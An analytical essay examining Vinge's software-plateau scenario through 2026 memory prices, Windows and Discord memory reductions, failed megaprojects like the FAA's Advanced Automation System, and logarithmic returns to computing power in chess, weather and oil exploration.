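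With 10,000 servers, the saving is $30,000. If the job takes 1,000 hours, it costs $100,000, and the company should still buy the memory. If memory becomes 4.5 times as expensive, the same 10,000 gigabytes cost $135,000, and the company should do the job instead.

The value of leaner code depends on expected memory prices as well as current ones. If the company replaces its servers every four years and the price of memory halves every two, the extra gigabyte costs a quarter as much in each new set of servers as in the one before. Over five sets, leaner code then saves 1.33 times what it saved on the first. If the price stays flat, it saves five times as much. A plateau would therefore make the same programming work almost four times as valuable, even without a rise in prices.

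The calculation is different for programs that run on customers' own machines, because the customers pay for the memory and the company pays the programmers. If a chat program with 100 million users used 700 megabytes less, each user would need $2.10 less memory, a total of $210 million. Fifty programmers working for a year to reduce its memory use would cost about $10 million, but the company has little reason to spend that money. Many users would not benefit, because their computers have memory to spare. The company has more reason to reduce memory use when customers can't run its program or stop buying the computers it comes with.

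### Why memory became expensive

In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers' revenue from DRAM, the main memory of computers, was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had risen only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, though some of the increase may reflect a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory.

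The extra demand came from AI data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Memory makes up 47% of that spending in 2026 and a forecast 68% in 2027. On these figures, memory would account for the whole increase in 2027, and spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%.

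Memory manufacturers gave priority to their best customers. In *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, the Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reports that they kept moving their most advanced production lines to server memory, and that the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027. PC makers expected this and continued to buy memory even as high prices hurt their sales. Smartphone production fell. Manufacturers couldn't quickly make more memory, because new factories take years to build and memory density, which once grew fast enough to multiply a factory's output, has almost stopped improving.

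Memory prices kept rising through the year, though more slowly toward the end. Suppliers signalled third-quarter increases of around 30%, according to Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026). TrendForce expected 13% to 18% for DRAM that quarter, as reported in TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). For the fourth quarter, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of 10% to 15% for DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash storage.

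### Microsoft's memory budgets

When Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ label for PCs that run AI features, it required at least 16 gigabytes of memory, as Chipp.in points out. Laptops with 8 gigabytes then returned to shops, and in July 2026 the company promised in *Windows quality* (2026) to reduce how much memory Windows uses on PCs with "8GB and above".

On 3 November Microsoft announced that everyday actions in Windows 11, such as opening the Start menu, were up to 20% faster than in January, and that a multitasking test was up to 40% faster (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft makes Windows 11 up to 40% faster on 8GB PCs*). In the test, Microsoft's engineers opened 20 browser tabs, a 4K video, large Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, the mail program and the file manager on one HP laptop and kept everything running.

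Some of the changes removed waste. Windows, the Edge browser and the Office programs together needed up to 900 megabytes less memory, up to 350 of them from Office. Windows Central's *Microsoft is eager to prove Windows 11 is just as good* adds that Windows no longer loads its Widgets panel in advance on PCs with 8 gigabytes of memory or less. Several parts of Windows that are web pages now share one browser engine instead of each running its own, much as Oberon shared its modules, and Microsoft is rewriting others as native Windows code. Microsoft also enforces limits on the extra software on PCs with 8 gigabytes, which Windows Central's *Windows 11 is using less RAM, Discord is ditching Electron* calls "memory budgets".

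Other changes made better use of memory without making any program smaller. Windows compresses inactive data more effectively and can keep up to two gigabytes more active data in memory instead of moving it to the much slower disk. Edge opens faster partly because it may already be running in the background, which uses more memory. The headline figures of 20% and 40% measure speed, so they don't show how much bloat Microsoft removed.

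In an independent test for Windows Central's *Is 8GB of RAM finally enough for Windows 11?*, Cale Hunt measured memory use under three workloads on an Acer laptop with 8 gigabytes of RAM, first with a year-old version of Windows 11 (25H2) and then after upgrading to the October 2026 version (26H2). The Japanese site ソフトアンテナ's *Windows 11 26H2、高負荷時のRAM消費を大幅削減していた。実機検証でも確認される* (2026) summarises the results for all three.

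| Workload | In use, old version | In use, new version | Committed, old version | Committed, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle after starting | 5.3 GB | 4.1 GB | 4.7 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 10 browser tabs, Word, Slack and Spotify | about 7 GB | 6.6 GB | | |
| 20 browser tabs and eight other programs | 7.3 GB | 6.8 GB | 15.2 GB | 10.4 GB |

Committed memory is the amount Windows has promised to running programs, whether it keeps their data in memory or on disk. On an idle laptop, memory in use fell by 23% but committed memory by only 6%, so part of the saving may come from keeping less data in memory rather than from needing less. Under the heaviest load, committed memory fell by 4.8 gigabytes, more than five times the largest saving Microsoft claimed. Hunt started from an older version than Microsoft did, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. Web pages change between visits and programs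 behave differently from one run to the next, so a test on a single laptop can easily exaggerate the saving.

The direction is hardly in doubt, though. In *Microsoft Just Made Windows 11 Up To 40% Faster On PCs*, Killian (2026) retested a handheld gaming PC whose 16 gigabytes of memory are shared with graphics. Some demanding games had run out of memory under the old version of Windows, and he could complete more of his tests under the new one.

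It is harder to establish whether high prices caused Microsoft's effort. Morales (2026), in *Microsoft vows to make Windows 11 fly on 8GB RAM*, says only that the shortage and the return of 8-gigabyte laptops were "likely" forcing the company to act. Microsoft had another motive, since its wider campaign to improve Windows began in March amid criticism, described by The American Bazaar, that the company was too focused on AI. But that criticism doesn't explain why it singled out PCs with little memory. A former head of Windows said he had wanted to cut the system's memory and storage needs by 20%, according to PC Gamer's *Former Windows boss reveals previous plans to reduce Windows 11's memory*. Microsoft apparently did not carry out that plan while memory was cheap, but it cut memory use by about that much, at least on an idle laptop, after memory became expensive.

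### Discord without a browser

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, is making a more radical change, reported two days after Microsoft's announcement. It is replacing its Electron program with one written entirely in Rust, a language that compiles to machine code as C does. Slashdot's *Discord Is Ditching Electron For Rust* (2026) quotes Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, who showed the new Windows program using 290 megabytes of memory. The current program can easily use a gigabyte or more for someone in a few of Discord's chat communities.

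According to InfoQ's *Discord Rewrites Desktop and Mobile Clients in Rust* (2026), the new program draws its windows directly with the computer's graphics processor instead of through a browser. It uses a framework written for the text editor Zed, and its desktop and phone versions share a core. Discord therefore expects to keep the main attraction of Electron, which was sharing code across devices, without most of the overhead.

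*Every Windows 11 app should kill Electron, and Discord just showed why* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Discord's new program uses 70% less memory than the old one, with two accounts signed in. The new program also opened before the old one had finished loading. But the new program's figure of 290 megabytes comes from the developer's own screenshot, while the old one's gigabyte is for ordinary use, so the true saving could be smaller. Users can't check it yet because Discord has announced the program but not released it.

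Discord is weaker evidence than Windows that expensive memory makes programmers more careful. Vishnevskiy did not mention memory prices. He wrote that Discord had used Rust since 2018 and that moving the whole program to it was "the holy grail". The work had also become cheaper, because AI agents could by then rewrite very large programs in days or months. In the comparison with servers, the job would have paid for itself at the old memory price if it had taken fewer than 300 hours instead of 1,000. Cheaper programming, as well as expensive memory, may therefore have contributed to leaner software in 2026.

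### A shortage is not a plateau

Vinge expected bloat to get worse as hardware growth levelled off, but in 2026, when memory became harder to afford, at least one very large program got smaller. This fits Parkinson's law, in which software expands because there is room. Sean Endicott of Windows Central gave the same explanation, writing that companies had felt little pressure to optimise while memory was inexpensive.

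Microsoft trimmed one of the largest and oldest programs in use within about a year, so the bloat it removed was a choice. Vinge had expected bloat because programmers could no longer manage their programs, but a higher price for memory would not have given them that ability. His explanation may still apply to the remaining 4.1 gigabytes, since it is easier to stop loading a panel of widgets than to simplify old code that thousands of other programs rely on. The reversal is also small so far, because at the pace Kennedy measured for Office, where memory use doubled every two years, a cut of 23% undoes about nine months of growth.

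The obvious objection is that hardware did not plateau. Memory became expensive in 2026 because AI companies wanted more of it than factories could supply, whereas in Vinge's 2007 version of the scenario, hardware stalls because too few people want better machines. The shortage also looks temporary. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects price increases to shrink to between zero and 5% a quarter by the second half of 2027, and Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year.

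The shortage is indeed no sign of a plateau, but the objection has less force against using the shortage to predict how programmers would behave in one. A programmer who has to fit a program into 8 gigabytes faces the same task whatever the reason for the limit. The important difference is in the incentives. A shortage raises prices suddenly, by a factor of 4.5 in this case, whereas a plateau would only stop them from falling. But people can wait for a shortage to end. In a plateau, memory would not get cheaper, so leaner code would keep its value for as long as the program was in use.

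The years before the shortage suggest that a slow approach to a plateau may not be enough to make programmers write efficient software. Growth in DRAM density had already slowed sharply, but programs kept growing, Microsoft asked for 16 gigabytes of memory, and buyers paid for more. Vinge imagined that a plateau would give programmers time to do things right, but they may use that time for efficiency only once their customers refuse to pay for more hardware.

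Growing bloat by itself is therefore slight evidence that hardware is still getting cheaper. It would point to a plateau of Vinge's kind only if programs kept growing for years while memory stayed expensive, since that would suggest that programmers couldn't stop it. Next year will allow a modest check. If TrendForce's forecasts for the four quarters of 2027 are right, DRAM will become 8% to 31% more expensive during the year, so the pressure on PC software will continue. If the same test on the same laptop then shows Windows using more memory again, cheap hardware can't fully explain the bloat.

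## Large software projects that failed

Vinge expected enormous software projects to fail outright, as well as programs to become bloated. In his 2007 account, these failures start the chain of events that ends with hardware stalling. One of his examples was air traffic control. US government auditors spent years following the country's attempt to replace its control computers and recorded in unusual detail what went wrong.

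### Three seconds of downtime a year

In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began looking into replacing the computers its controllers used. Two years later it expected the replacement, the Advanced Automation System (AAS), to cost $2.5 billion and be finished in 1996, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. IBM and Hughes Aircraft produced competing designs, and IBM won the development contract in 1988.

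American air traffic controllers work in three kinds of facility. Airport towers direct planes on and near the runways, terminal facilities handle those within 20 to 30 miles of the airport, and en route centres handle traffic between those areas. The FAA wanted new hardware and software for all three. It also planned to merge more than 230 terminal and en route facilities into 23, according to *Advanced Automation System*, Li's 1994 testimony to Congress for GAO.

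The FAA required key parts of the system to work 99.99999% of the time, which allowed about three seconds of downtime a year. A single one-minute restart would use up the allowance for 19 years. The software therefore had to detect its own failures and recover from them without losing data, and engineers would have had to install updates while controllers were using the system. Almost six years into the contract, the FAA and IBM had still not agreed on how to do that. The solutions they had discussed would have cost an estimated $350 million.

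The new consoles for the en route centres caused the most trouble. Their schedule slipped by 19 months in 1990 and by another 14 in 1992, and in March 1994 an FAA task force expected a further delay of 20 months. In one trial IBM kept the software running for 49 hours on 62 consoles, nearly twice as long as the trial required, but the contract called for 210 consoles running continuously. IBM had almost 2,100 open problem reports and considered about 800 of them serious enough to fix before formal testing, while the FAA's manager put the number at 400.

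The official post-mortem, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998), calls software development the project's "Achilles' heel". Programmers added, changed or deleted an amount of code equal to about 100% of the consoles' total, so on average they rewrote every line once. The FAA caused much of this rework. It modified the contract more than 300 times in six years and struggled to decide on the colours of the screens and the format of electronic flight strips, which were to replace the paper slips controllers use to track flights. SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, an entry in an engineering reference work, counts over 500 changes to the consoles' requirements in 1990. These changes forced programmers to rewrite 150,000 lines, which cost $242 million, or about $1,600 a line.

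By 1994 the estimated cost had tripled to $7.6 billion, with delays of eight years or more, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control*. Congress had granted about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested, so lack of money was not the reason. The auditors blamed excessive ambition, weak oversight of IBM, unstable requirements and a badly written contract. Over 80% of the spending was under terms that reimbursed IBM for its costs, so the government mainly paid for the delays.

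### What the FAA salvaged

In 1994 the FAA dropped some parts of its Advanced Automation System (AAS) and scaled down others, but it never ended the contract as a whole. People often say, incorrectly, that it cancelled AAS after spending $2.6 billion. The auditors estimated how much of the $1.5 billion spent on the main contract had been useful.

| Part of the system | Spent ($ million) | Salvaged ($ million) | Outcome |
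|---|---|---|---|
| Links to radars and weather systems | 95 | 95 | In use at en route centres |
| Consoles and software for en route centres | 806 | 337 | Scaled down in 1994 |
| System for terminal facilities | 397 | 21 | Cancelled in 1994 |
| System for towers | 96 | 4 | Abandoned a few years later |
| Central computers for en route centres | 29 | 0 | Cancelled in 1994 |
| Laboratories and other costs | 79 | 45 | |

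The full $2.6 billion includes the design competition and supporting projects. The auditors judged that about $1.5 billion of it was lost and $1.1 billion was useful. These figures are rough because the FAA had never analysed in detail what it could reuse, and for many related projects its officials assumed that 40% to 44% of the work had value.

IBM finished only the least complex part. The FAA then simplified the rest by relaxing or dropping six requirements, and accepted five minutes of malfunctions a year instead of three seconds. The scaled-down version used about 40% of the original console software. The project had grown beyond what its programmers could manage, as Vinge's second cause implies, but the FAA had set the project's scope and could reduce it.

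### The replacement under way in 2026

The FAA did eventually get new software. Its terminal facilities now use a system called STARS, and its en route centres use one called ERAM. NextGen, a broader modernisation launched in 2003, was less successful. An inspector general's audit found that it had achieved about 16% of its expected benefits by the end of 2024 (Shepardson, 2025, *FAA 'NextGen' US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget*). Shepardson calls it a $15 billion project, while Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* gives a figure of $36 billion, probably because it also counts spending by airlines.

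The current attempt is the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress provided $12.5 billion for it in July 2025, and the government wants another $20 billion, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm. The first phase, due by December 2028, mostly replaces equipment. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper connections with optical fibre by May 2026. The second phase covers the software that tracks aircraft and manages traffic, and the FAA has no date for starting or finishing it.

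Part of that second phase revives an idea from AAS. *Air Traffic Management of the Future* (2026), published by Leidos, a contractor in the field, reports that the FAA wants to replace STARS and ERAM with one system for both kinds of facility. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* explains that the agency now plans to begin with high-altitude en route traffic and expand only as the software is shown to work. The equipment is further along than the software, but the difficulty of the software may not be the only reason. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April that vital software updates lacked funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* (2026).

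Some of the old management problems have also returned. In September 2026 GAO found that the FAA had no full cost estimate and was running the first phase on 11,389 project schedules. Nobody had combined the schedules, so different projects had booked work at the same sites without coordinating it. A month earlier, officials were reportedly considering a smaller role for Peraton, the company they had hired under a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the whole system (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*).

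On 13 November a telecommunications failure halted departures across the United States. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026), old equipment became unstable when the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern network equipment easily handles that load, which is at most about 250 attempts a second. Far better hardware had been on sale for years, but the FAA had not finished moving to it.

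### The FBI's case files and Canada's payroll

The FBI's Virtual Case File, a database meant to help agents connect scattered pieces of intelligence, was a smaller failure. The bureau abandoned it in 2005 after spending $170 million without deploying any of it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*. The database was part of a larger programme, Trilogy, which did deliver new computers and networks. The FBI put a successor, Sentinel, into service in 2012, after taking over much of the work from its contractor and building the system in short stages.

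Canada's Phoenix payroll system, introduced in 2016 for about 300,000 federal employees, had to apply some 80,000 pay rules. Its business case promised fewer payroll staff, cheaper maintenance and more accurate pay. Phoenix achieved none of these aims, as Schulz notes in *Project management lessons from the Phoenix HR payroll system fiasco*, and costs rose. Its managers had kept to their original budget partly by leaving out functions, so a survey of costs alone might have counted Phoenix as a success at launch. The IRPP policy memo *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026) recommends that Canada cap spending on such projects and split large ones into smaller ones.

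### The software crisis and essential complexity

Complaints about large software projects are older than the microprocessor. In October 1968 about fifty computer scientists and managers met in Garmisch, Germany, at a conference sponsored by NATO, to discuss why big programs arrived late, cost too much and often didn't work. The conference popularized the term "software crisis", although some participants thought it exaggerated. In 1972 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed better hardware. He argued that programming had been a mild problem when computers were weak and had become a gigantic one as they grew more powerful.

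Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a famously late operating system at IBM, gave the most influential explanation in his 1986 paper "No Silver Bullet". He divided the complexity of programming into two kinds. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as having to write instructions in the processor's own code, and better tools can remove it. Essential complexity comes from the problem and remains whatever tools are used. If users need a program to do thirty different things, it has to do all thirty in any programming language.

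Brooks used this distinction to limit what any new tool could achieve. If a share a of all the work is accidental, removing it completely makes programmers more productive by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

If half the work is accidental, removing all of it doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires at least 90% of the work to be accidental, and Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed too much accidental work for the remaining share to be that large. He concluded that software productivity would never double every two years as hardware did. But he considered hardware the exception, because no other technology had improved so quickly. By this argument, a wide gap between hardware and software is normal while hardware is improving, and is little evidence of whether that improvement will stop.

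AAS suggests, however, that customers can reduce a project's essential complexity by asking for less. Controllers need to keep aircraft apart, but the FAA found that they could do without the three-second limit.

Brooks also thought that software gets harder as it grows because its parts rarely repeat. A chip designer can copy a memory cell a billion times, whereas a programmer who needs the same routine twice writes it once and calls it from both places. Growing a program therefore mostly means adding new kinds of parts, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 200 parts has 19,900.

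Correcting an error can introduce new ones. Suppose that each correction introduces r new errors on average, which programmers must also correct. Removing one original error then takes an average of 1/(1 − r) corrections, which is two if r is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and twenty if it is 0.95. At r = 1 the work never ends. When r is close to 1, making the program slightly more tangled can turn a late project into one that is impossible to finish. If there is a limit to the complexity programmers can manage, they probably reach it as r approaches 1.

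### Counting failures

*Why Software Fails*, by the risk consultant Robert Charette, estimated in 2005 that organisations abandon 5% to 15% of their IT projects before or shortly after delivery, and 15% to 20% of those with budgets of at least $10 million. The higher rate is an informed opinion based on Charette's decades of consulting rather than on a sample of projects. He also cited studies in which large projects failed three to five times as often as small ones.

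The most quoted statistics come from the Standish Group, a research firm. For its first survey, in 1994, it asked 365 IT managers about their projects. It counted 16% of the projects as successes, meaning they were on time, on budget and had all the planned functions. Organisations had cancelled 31%, and the remaining 53% were late, over budget or lacked some of those functions. Among projects that overran or failed, the average cost overrun was 189%.

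In 2006, Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold compared Standish's overrun figure with those from other surveys. The others found averages of around 30%, and Standish had not explained its method well enough for anyone to account for the difference. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected in 2010 that Standish's definition of success measures how well a project matches its forecast, not whether the result is useful. A company that doubles every estimate before starting will score better than one whose honest estimates are too low as often as they are too high.

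In a BCG survey that asked managers for their impressions, nearly half said that more than 30% of their organisation's technology projects ran late or over budget, even though the survey excluded the largest kinds of project. This suggests that overruns are also common in projects of ordinary size, but delays are much less serious than abandonment.

Estimates of the total cost of failure are the least reliable of these numbers. In November 2025 Charette put the American cost of failed software development in 2022 at $260 billion, as quoted by Nielsen in *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*. Slashdot's *Estimated Cost of Poor Software Quality in the U.S. in 2020* describes an industry report that gives the same figure for 2020, so Charette's was probably not a new measurement. His own estimate in 2005 was $25 billion to $75 billion over five years, or $5 billion to $15 billion a year.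 The later figure is at least seventeen times as high, and IT spending grew far less than that, which suggests that the two estimates cover different things. According to InfoQ's *Just How Much Do Failed IT Projects Cost?* (2013), an estimate of $6 trillion worldwide for 2009 drew so much criticism that other researchers recalculated it.

### Why the average misleads

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, took a better approach by collecting the budgets and final costs of individual projects. In 2011 he and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 IT projects had an average cost overrun of 27%, but one-sixth of them overran by an average of 200%. Those projects add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Hardly any project had an overrun close to 27%. AAS, whose estimate tripled, was typical of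 the worst sixth.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. In 2022 Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined 5,392 IT projects and found that the overruns follow a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the overrun divides the number of projects with overruns at least that large by the same factor. Suppose the factor is two and 100 out of 1,000 projects have overruns of at least 100%. Then 50 have overruns of at least 200%, and 25 of at least 400%. Each range has half as many projects as the one before, but their overruns are twice as large, so it adds the same amount to the total. The average doesn't approach a fixed value as the sample grows, because larger samples include rarer and more expensive overruns.

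The table of 31 failures in Charette (2005) shows the same effect in dollars. For 19 of them, it gives the cost of a cancelled or abandoned system. The two most expensive are AAS and the $4 billion tax modernisation that the US tax authority, the IRS, abandoned in 1997.

| Projects included | Average cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | $475 million | $55 million |
| Without the IRS | $280 million | $49 million |
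| Without the IRS and AAS | $143 million | $44 million |

Leaving out two projects reduces the average cost by 70% but the median by only 19%. Charette chose notable failures, so neither the average nor the median represents failed projects in general. A difference in the average cost of failure between two decades may reflect little more than whether the list happened to include a disaster like the IRS's.

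Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suggested that chain reactions produce the power law. In their simulations, a problem in one component spread to others that depended on it and could cause a huge overrun. This is consistent with Brooks's explanation of why large programs are hard, and with the arithmetic of corrections that cause new errors.

### More failures or larger ones

In a 2025 review, which Pam (2025) reproduces at length in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing*, Charette wrote that success rates had "not markedly improved" in twenty years, while annual IT spending rose from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion after inflation. If the share of spending lost to failed projects stayed the same, the loss would have grown 3.3-fold without programmers getting any worse. In *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates*, Arcidiacono (2026) compared figures for 2017 and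 2025 and also found the rates largely unchanged, though he relied partly on Standish data.

There is little evidence that failures have become more frequent relative to the number of projects. In 2015 Charette and Joshua Romero reviewed a decade of failures for IEEE Spectrum and wrote that it was impossible to say whether failures were more common, although their total consequences seemed worse. Another passage from the same series, quoted in High Scalability's *Five Lessons from Ten Years of IT Failures*, says failures were "occurring more regularly". The more cautious statement is easier to defend, because Charette and Romero picked their cases by hand and had no count of successful projects.

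The largest failures can grow simply because there are more projects. With the power law in the example above, ten times as many projects would typically produce a worst overrun ten times as large. Growth in the industry alone could therefore produce the increasingly spectacular failures that Vinge expected. Failure rates for projects of the same size would be more informative, but nobody has published a reliable series.

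Charette thought bad decisions by project managers were probably the greatest single cause of failure. Of the twelve common causes he listed in 2005, only one, the inability to handle a project's complexity, directly matches Vinge's explanation. But the causes are hard to separate. Indecision about screen colours does little harm in a small program, but in AAS it held up a system with millions of lines of code. Skilled programmers can also fail when the task changes. The group that abandoned a $165 million travel reservation system in 1992 included the company behind Sabre, one of the most successful reservation systems ever built.

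More powerful hardware contributes indirectly to these failures, as Dijkstra thought, because it encourages customers to ask for more. But it can't be the main cause of a particular failure, since other projects succeeded on the same machines. Charette doubts that AI will soon rescue large projects, because so much depends on organisational politics. AI agents have since rewritten very large programs quickly, but the old programs already defined what the new ones should do, whereas the FAA spent years failing to decide this for its own system.

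### Failed projects and demand for hardware

For Vinge's chain to work, disappointed customers have to buy less hardware. AAS had the opposite effect, at least at first, because its delay forced the FAA to install what the agency's auditors called expensive interim systems. GAO expected one replacement of old equipment to cost $60 million. The FAA also still needed new consoles and bought simpler ones. The FBI kept the computers and networks it had received under Trilogy.

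Total IT spending was on course to rise 14% in 2025, the fastest growth since 1996, according to ITPro's *Global IT spending set to hit a 30-year high*. In December, Minton (2025) of the research firm IDC saw no sign of a slowdown and forecast another 10% for 2026. Spending might have grown faster if more projects had succeeded, though nobody can measure that. But half a century of failures since the Garmisch conference did not weaken demand enough for manufacturers to delay better hardware. Large project failures are therefore very weak evidence of a coming plateau.

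Companies' AI projects may be the newest wave of failures. International Business Times' *Most Tech Leaders Have Canceled an AI Project Over Legacy System Limits* (2026) reports that 84% of technology leaders had cancelled at least one AI project because of old systems. The share of projects cancelled could be much lower, because a leader who cancelled one project out of ten counts as much as one who cancelled all ten. If each leader had run ten projects with an independent 17% chance of cancellation, about 84% would have cancelled at least one. Gross's *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the consultancy Gartner. It adds that many companies don't know how to measure an AI project's success or when to stop one, so it is hard to know what the 25% achieved. A cancelled trial may also cost very little compared with AAS. Even if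 the surveys are right, the failures did not stop AI companies from buying memory faster than factories could make it in 2026.

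## Computing power and results in chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Even finished large software systems may gain little from better hardware. According to what Vinge called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best they can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth or memory. Researchers have since measured how results in several fields depend on computing power, and others have run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

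### The logarithmic rule

If E is effectiveness and H is hardware power, the rule is

E = k log H

With logarithms to base 10, each tenfold increase in hardware adds k to effectiveness, so a millionfold increase adds 6k. Going from a million units of hardware power to a trillion raises effectiveness from 6k to 12k, which only doubles it. Counting the same hardware in thousands of units gives 3k and 9k, a tripling. Since the ratio depends on the choice of unit, it is safer to describe the gain as a fixed amount for each tenfold increase.

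If hardware power doubles every two years, it grows tenfold every 6.6 years, and effectiveness rises by k each time. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces linear gains in results. If hardware stops improving, effectiveness stays constant.

This makes the rule a poor sign of a plateau, because it describes how results depend on hardware and could hold just as well while hardware is growing fast. A finding that each doubling of computing power brings the same small improvement is no evidence of how many more doublings are coming. In a plateau, the steady gains would stop.

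Programs that search through possibilities follow the rule because each further step multiplies the number of possibilities. A chess program that considers ten moves at every turn must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead, so each tenfold increase in speed adds one turn. But better programming can change k. If the program ignores bad moves and considers only three at each turn, it can look between twelve and thirteen turns ahead by examining the same million positions.

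### Evidence from five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tested the relationship in five fields. For each field, they collected data on performance and the computing power used to achieve it, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of that line corresponds to k.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
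|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

An Elo rating summarises a player's results, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a match will go. In the chess data, which cover programs from 1957 to 2019, ratings rose by about 38 points a year while computing power grew by 38% a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also describes "fairly regular progress", which is what exponential hardware growth should produce under the logarithmic rule. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in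 1997, had expected a similar gain of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

For chess, the study measured computing power by the number of positions a program examined per second. A programmer can raise that number on the same machine by writing more efficient code, so some of what the study counts as hardware progress comes from better software.

The average error in three-day temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US government's weather agency, fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The agency's models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation, which would reduce the error by about 0.3 °F at the rate the study found. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometre wide and other refinements, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing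 power. If the trend held that far, the error would fall by 1.1 °F.

NOAA's computing power grew by 48% a year, or tenfold about every six years. If hardware stopped improving and the agency could add computing power only by spending 5% more each year, a tenfold increase would take 47 years. The next third of a degree would then take just as long, unless the agency found better methods.

The protein figures are much less certain. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and researchers test programs that predict this shape in a regular contest called CASP. Thompson and his co-authors read about 200 papers from these contests but could work out the computing power for only five programs. Two were successive versions of AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind, and Thompson's team estimated the first version's computing power from a similar program.

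The oil result is the hardest to take at face value. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and use supercomputers to turn the echoes into a picture of the rock. The study dropped three of the four companies it set out to cover, two because they had too few data points and Chevron because its reported success rate kept jumping between 0% and 100%. For BP, it estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the success rate of exploratory offshore wells by 43 percentage points, while the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easy oil ran out.

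BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 228 points to the success rate, while the downward trend would subtract 294. No success rate can change by more than 100 points, so neither effect can be that large over the whole period. When two estimates this large nearly cancel, a small error in one produces a large error in the other. Computing power probably helped BP find oil, but 43 points is not a reliable measure of how much.

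### Elo points, odds and degrees

The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the chess and Go results support Vinge's rule less strongly than they appear to. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, playing strength follows a power law. The exponent is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in computing power divided by 400, or about 0.6 for chess.

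The table shows a chess program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. A draw counts as half a win.

| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

If hardware grows exponentially, then for the same games the odds also grow exponentially, the Elo lead grows linearly, and the expected score levels off. Vinge's rule therefore underestimates growth in the odds and overestimates growth in the score. He never defined effectiveness, so the rule can't be judged right or wrong about chess until someone does.

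In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that the right measure depends on what people value. They note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so better hardware no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat human players. Consistent with this, Thompson and colleagues report that the cost of chess computers peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell. Oil companies, by contrast, kept buying bigger supercomputers because one more successful well can be worth many millions of dollars. Whether logarithmic returns lead to the weak demand that Vinge expected therefore also depends on how much the next improvement is worth.

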